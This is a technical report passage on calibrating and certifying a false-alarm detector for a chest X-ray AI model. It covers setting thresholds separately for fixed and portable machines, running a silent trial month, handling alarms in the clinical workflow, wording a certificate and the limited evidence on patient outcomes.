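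The calculation also assumes that staff respond to the alarms they have time for. With one foreign image a day and a 50% detection rate, only one alarm in five would be true, and staff may stop responding. Most of the intensive-care alarms that Syed and Yasaei studied were also false, but their data don't show how staff responded. No formula gives the point at which a particular team stops paying attention, but the hospital can record how long staff take to open each alarm and choose a lower α if they slow down.

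The hospital sets δ at 5%, because slightly exceeding the budget would be a nuisance but not a danger. An alarm that automatically takes the model out of use would justify a δ of 1% or less.

### The X-ray alarm: collecting cases and setting thresholds

The hospital fixes the versions of the model and the score, and tunes the score on older images from other patients. It also tests the score on archived lateral views, limb X-rays and images of children, because certifying an alarm that misses them would be of little use. It then commits to one score and to the rank procedure, so it doesn't have to divide δ among several candidates.

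During one month of calibration, the hospital reads 6,000 images from 1,500 patients and randomly selects one image per patient. Of these patients, 1,440 had their X-rays on fixed machines and 60 on a portable bedside machine, which supplies ten of the hospital's 200 daily images. Bedside patients are often very ill, and their images often show tubes and wires, so the hospital wants a separate guarantee for them. It divides the 5% failure probability equally between the two groups.

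Certifying a 1% limit on false alarms at this confidence would take 368 patients. The hospital has only 60 for the portable machine, so it does not certify that limit. Those 60 patients do support a limit of 6%, or 0.6 false alarms a day. To keep the total at two false alarms a day, the hospital sets a stricter limit of 0.7% for the fixed machines.

| | Fixed machines | Portable machine |
|---|---|---|
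| Images per day | 190 | 10 |
| Independent calibration cases | 1,440 | 60 |
| Certified limit | 0.7% | 6% |
| Threshold | 4th-highest score | highest score |
| Chance of a calibration set that breaks the limit | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| False alarms per day at the limit | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Expected false alarms per day | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The hospital cannot use the fifth-highest score for the fixed machines, because its failure probability is 2.7%, just over the 2.5% allowed. At the limits, the two groups together cause 1.93 false alarms a day, within the original budget of two. The daily figures assume that patients with many images are no more likely to set off the alarm than others. The hospital has to check this later by counting alarms on all images.

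The certificate allows a much higher false-alarm rate for bedside patients than for everyone else, and the hospital should say so. If the portable machine continues to image two new patients a day, the hospital will have enough cases to certify a 1% limit after about six months. If it had only 15 bedside patients, the lowest limit it could certify would be 22%, and it would do better to issue no certificate for that group and have someone check all ten images each day.

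Before the hospital accepts the thresholds, a reviewer checks the highest-scoring images in each group and removes any foreign ones.

### The silent run

The hospital next runs the alarm for another month without showing its output to the staff who use the model. A reviewer looks at every flagged image and decides whether it is ordinary or foreign. This trial is meant to find mistakes that can't be found from the mathematics alone, such as a software setting that differs between the archive and live use.

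For the formal comparison, the hospital again takes one random image from each new patient. If the numbers of patients are the same as before, 17 or more false alarms on the fixed machines, or eight or more on the portable machine, would be a reason to stop. Each result would have less than a 3% chance of occurring even if the true rate were exactly at the certified limit. The hospital should then look for the cause, recalibrate, and begin a new silent run. It shouldn't raise the threshold to make the failed month pass, because that month could then no longer serve as an independent test.

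Four or fewer false alarms among 1,440 patients would independently confirm the 0.7% limit with 95% confidence. Five to 16 would neither confirm nor refute it, and even a good alarm is quite likely to produce a result in that range, so the hospital shouldn't treat it as a failure. The certificate is based on the calibration set, and the silent run is only a check for signs that something has gone wrong.

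The hospital also counts alarms on all 6,000 images. It should expect about 21 false alarms, or about 58 if both rates are at their limits. If the count were much higher but the results for one image per patient were normal, a few patients with many X-rays would be causing most of the alarms. The hospital could then group alarms by patient, so that the radiographer deals with each patient once.

Counting the true alarms gives the hospital its first estimate of how useful the alarm is. If there are 21 false alarms and no true ones in a month, the certificate may still be correct, but the hospital has to decide whether the alarm is worth the work. Checking a random sample of unflagged images would show whether the alarm is missing foreign images.

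### When an alarm goes off

Each shift needs one named person to respond to alarms and a second to take over if the first is busy. The software withholds the model's answer for a flagged image and sends the image to a radiologist as if the model didn't exist. The patient must not wait for someone to deal with the alarm.

If the hospital uses the model to move urgent cases to the front of the queue, an image that sets off the alarm gets no priority from the model, and a patient with a collapsed lung could end up at the back. The hospital should put flagged images near the front until someone has looked at them. With two or three alarms a day, this hardly delays anyone else.

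If the radiographer finds a lateral view or a limb, the image goes to the right queue. If the image is ordinary, the radiographer releases the model's answer and marks the alarm as false, which also returns the image to the pool for the next calibration. If nobody responds within an agreed time, the radiologist reads the image without the model. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of staff time and means the radiologist loses the model's help on one image.

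Clinicians still need to review unflagged images as carefully as before, and the hospital shouldn't use the certificate to justify letting the model read them alone.

The hospital needs the manufacturer to give it access to the raw scores, since a record of which images set off the alarm isn't enough to set a threshold. It also needs permission to set the threshold and the exact versions of the model and score. The manufacturer must give notice before any software update, because an update ends the certificate and the hospital might not otherwise know.

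### A model certificate

The wording below combines this example's results. A hospital would add version numbers, dates and the name of the person responsible.

> With at least 95% confidence, this alarm goes off on at most 0.7% of ordinary images from our fixed X-ray machines and at most 6% of ordinary images from our portable machine. Each rate refers to a random image of a random patient. Ordinary images are frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken at this hospital with the listed machines, exposure protocol and processing software. We set the thresholds on one random image from each of 1,440 calibration patients for the fixed machines and 60 for the portable machine. We chose the score, the limits and the procedure before we saw these patients' scores. The 95% refers to the draw of calibration patients; on average, at least 95 of every 100 hospitals that follow this procedure obtain thresholds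 that meet both limits. The certificate assumes that the calibration patients are independent draws from the population described above, that future images come from the same population, and that no calibration patient contributed images to the training of the model or the score. It does not limit how many foreign images the alarm misses, show that the model reads any image correctly, or give a separate guarantee for other patient groups. It expires after six months, or earlier if we change the model, the score, a machine, the exposure protocol, the processing software or the patients we accept, or if a monthly check finds too many false alarms.

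An auditor should start with the second paragraph, which readers are most likely to skip. The auditor cannot tell from the thresholds alone whether someone compared scores without disclosing it or discarded a calibration, and so needs dated records of the choices, including any attempt that ended without a certificate.

A manufacturer can use the same wording for its own calibration population, but "our machines" then means the machines at the hospitals that supplied the data. Such a certificate gives a buyer reason to try the alarm, but it doesn't replace local calibration.

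### Evidence from working hospitals

The medical experiments on these methods provide little evidence about what happens once staff depend on an alarm. Zamzmi and colleagues tested their charts in a simulated clinic, and Syed and Yasaei replayed recorded alarms. Neither study could measure whether clinicians still respond to a certified alarm after six months of use, or whether they check unflagged cases less carefully because of the alarm.

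AuntMinnie reports that a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that developers had tested only three of the more than 1,300 authorised medical AI devices for whether they improve patients' health. A false-alarm certificate wouldn't show whether the alarm helps patients. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how often the model's errors end up in a diagnosis when the alarm is switched on and when it runs silently. With one foreign image a day, that comparison would take much longer than the month needed for calibration.
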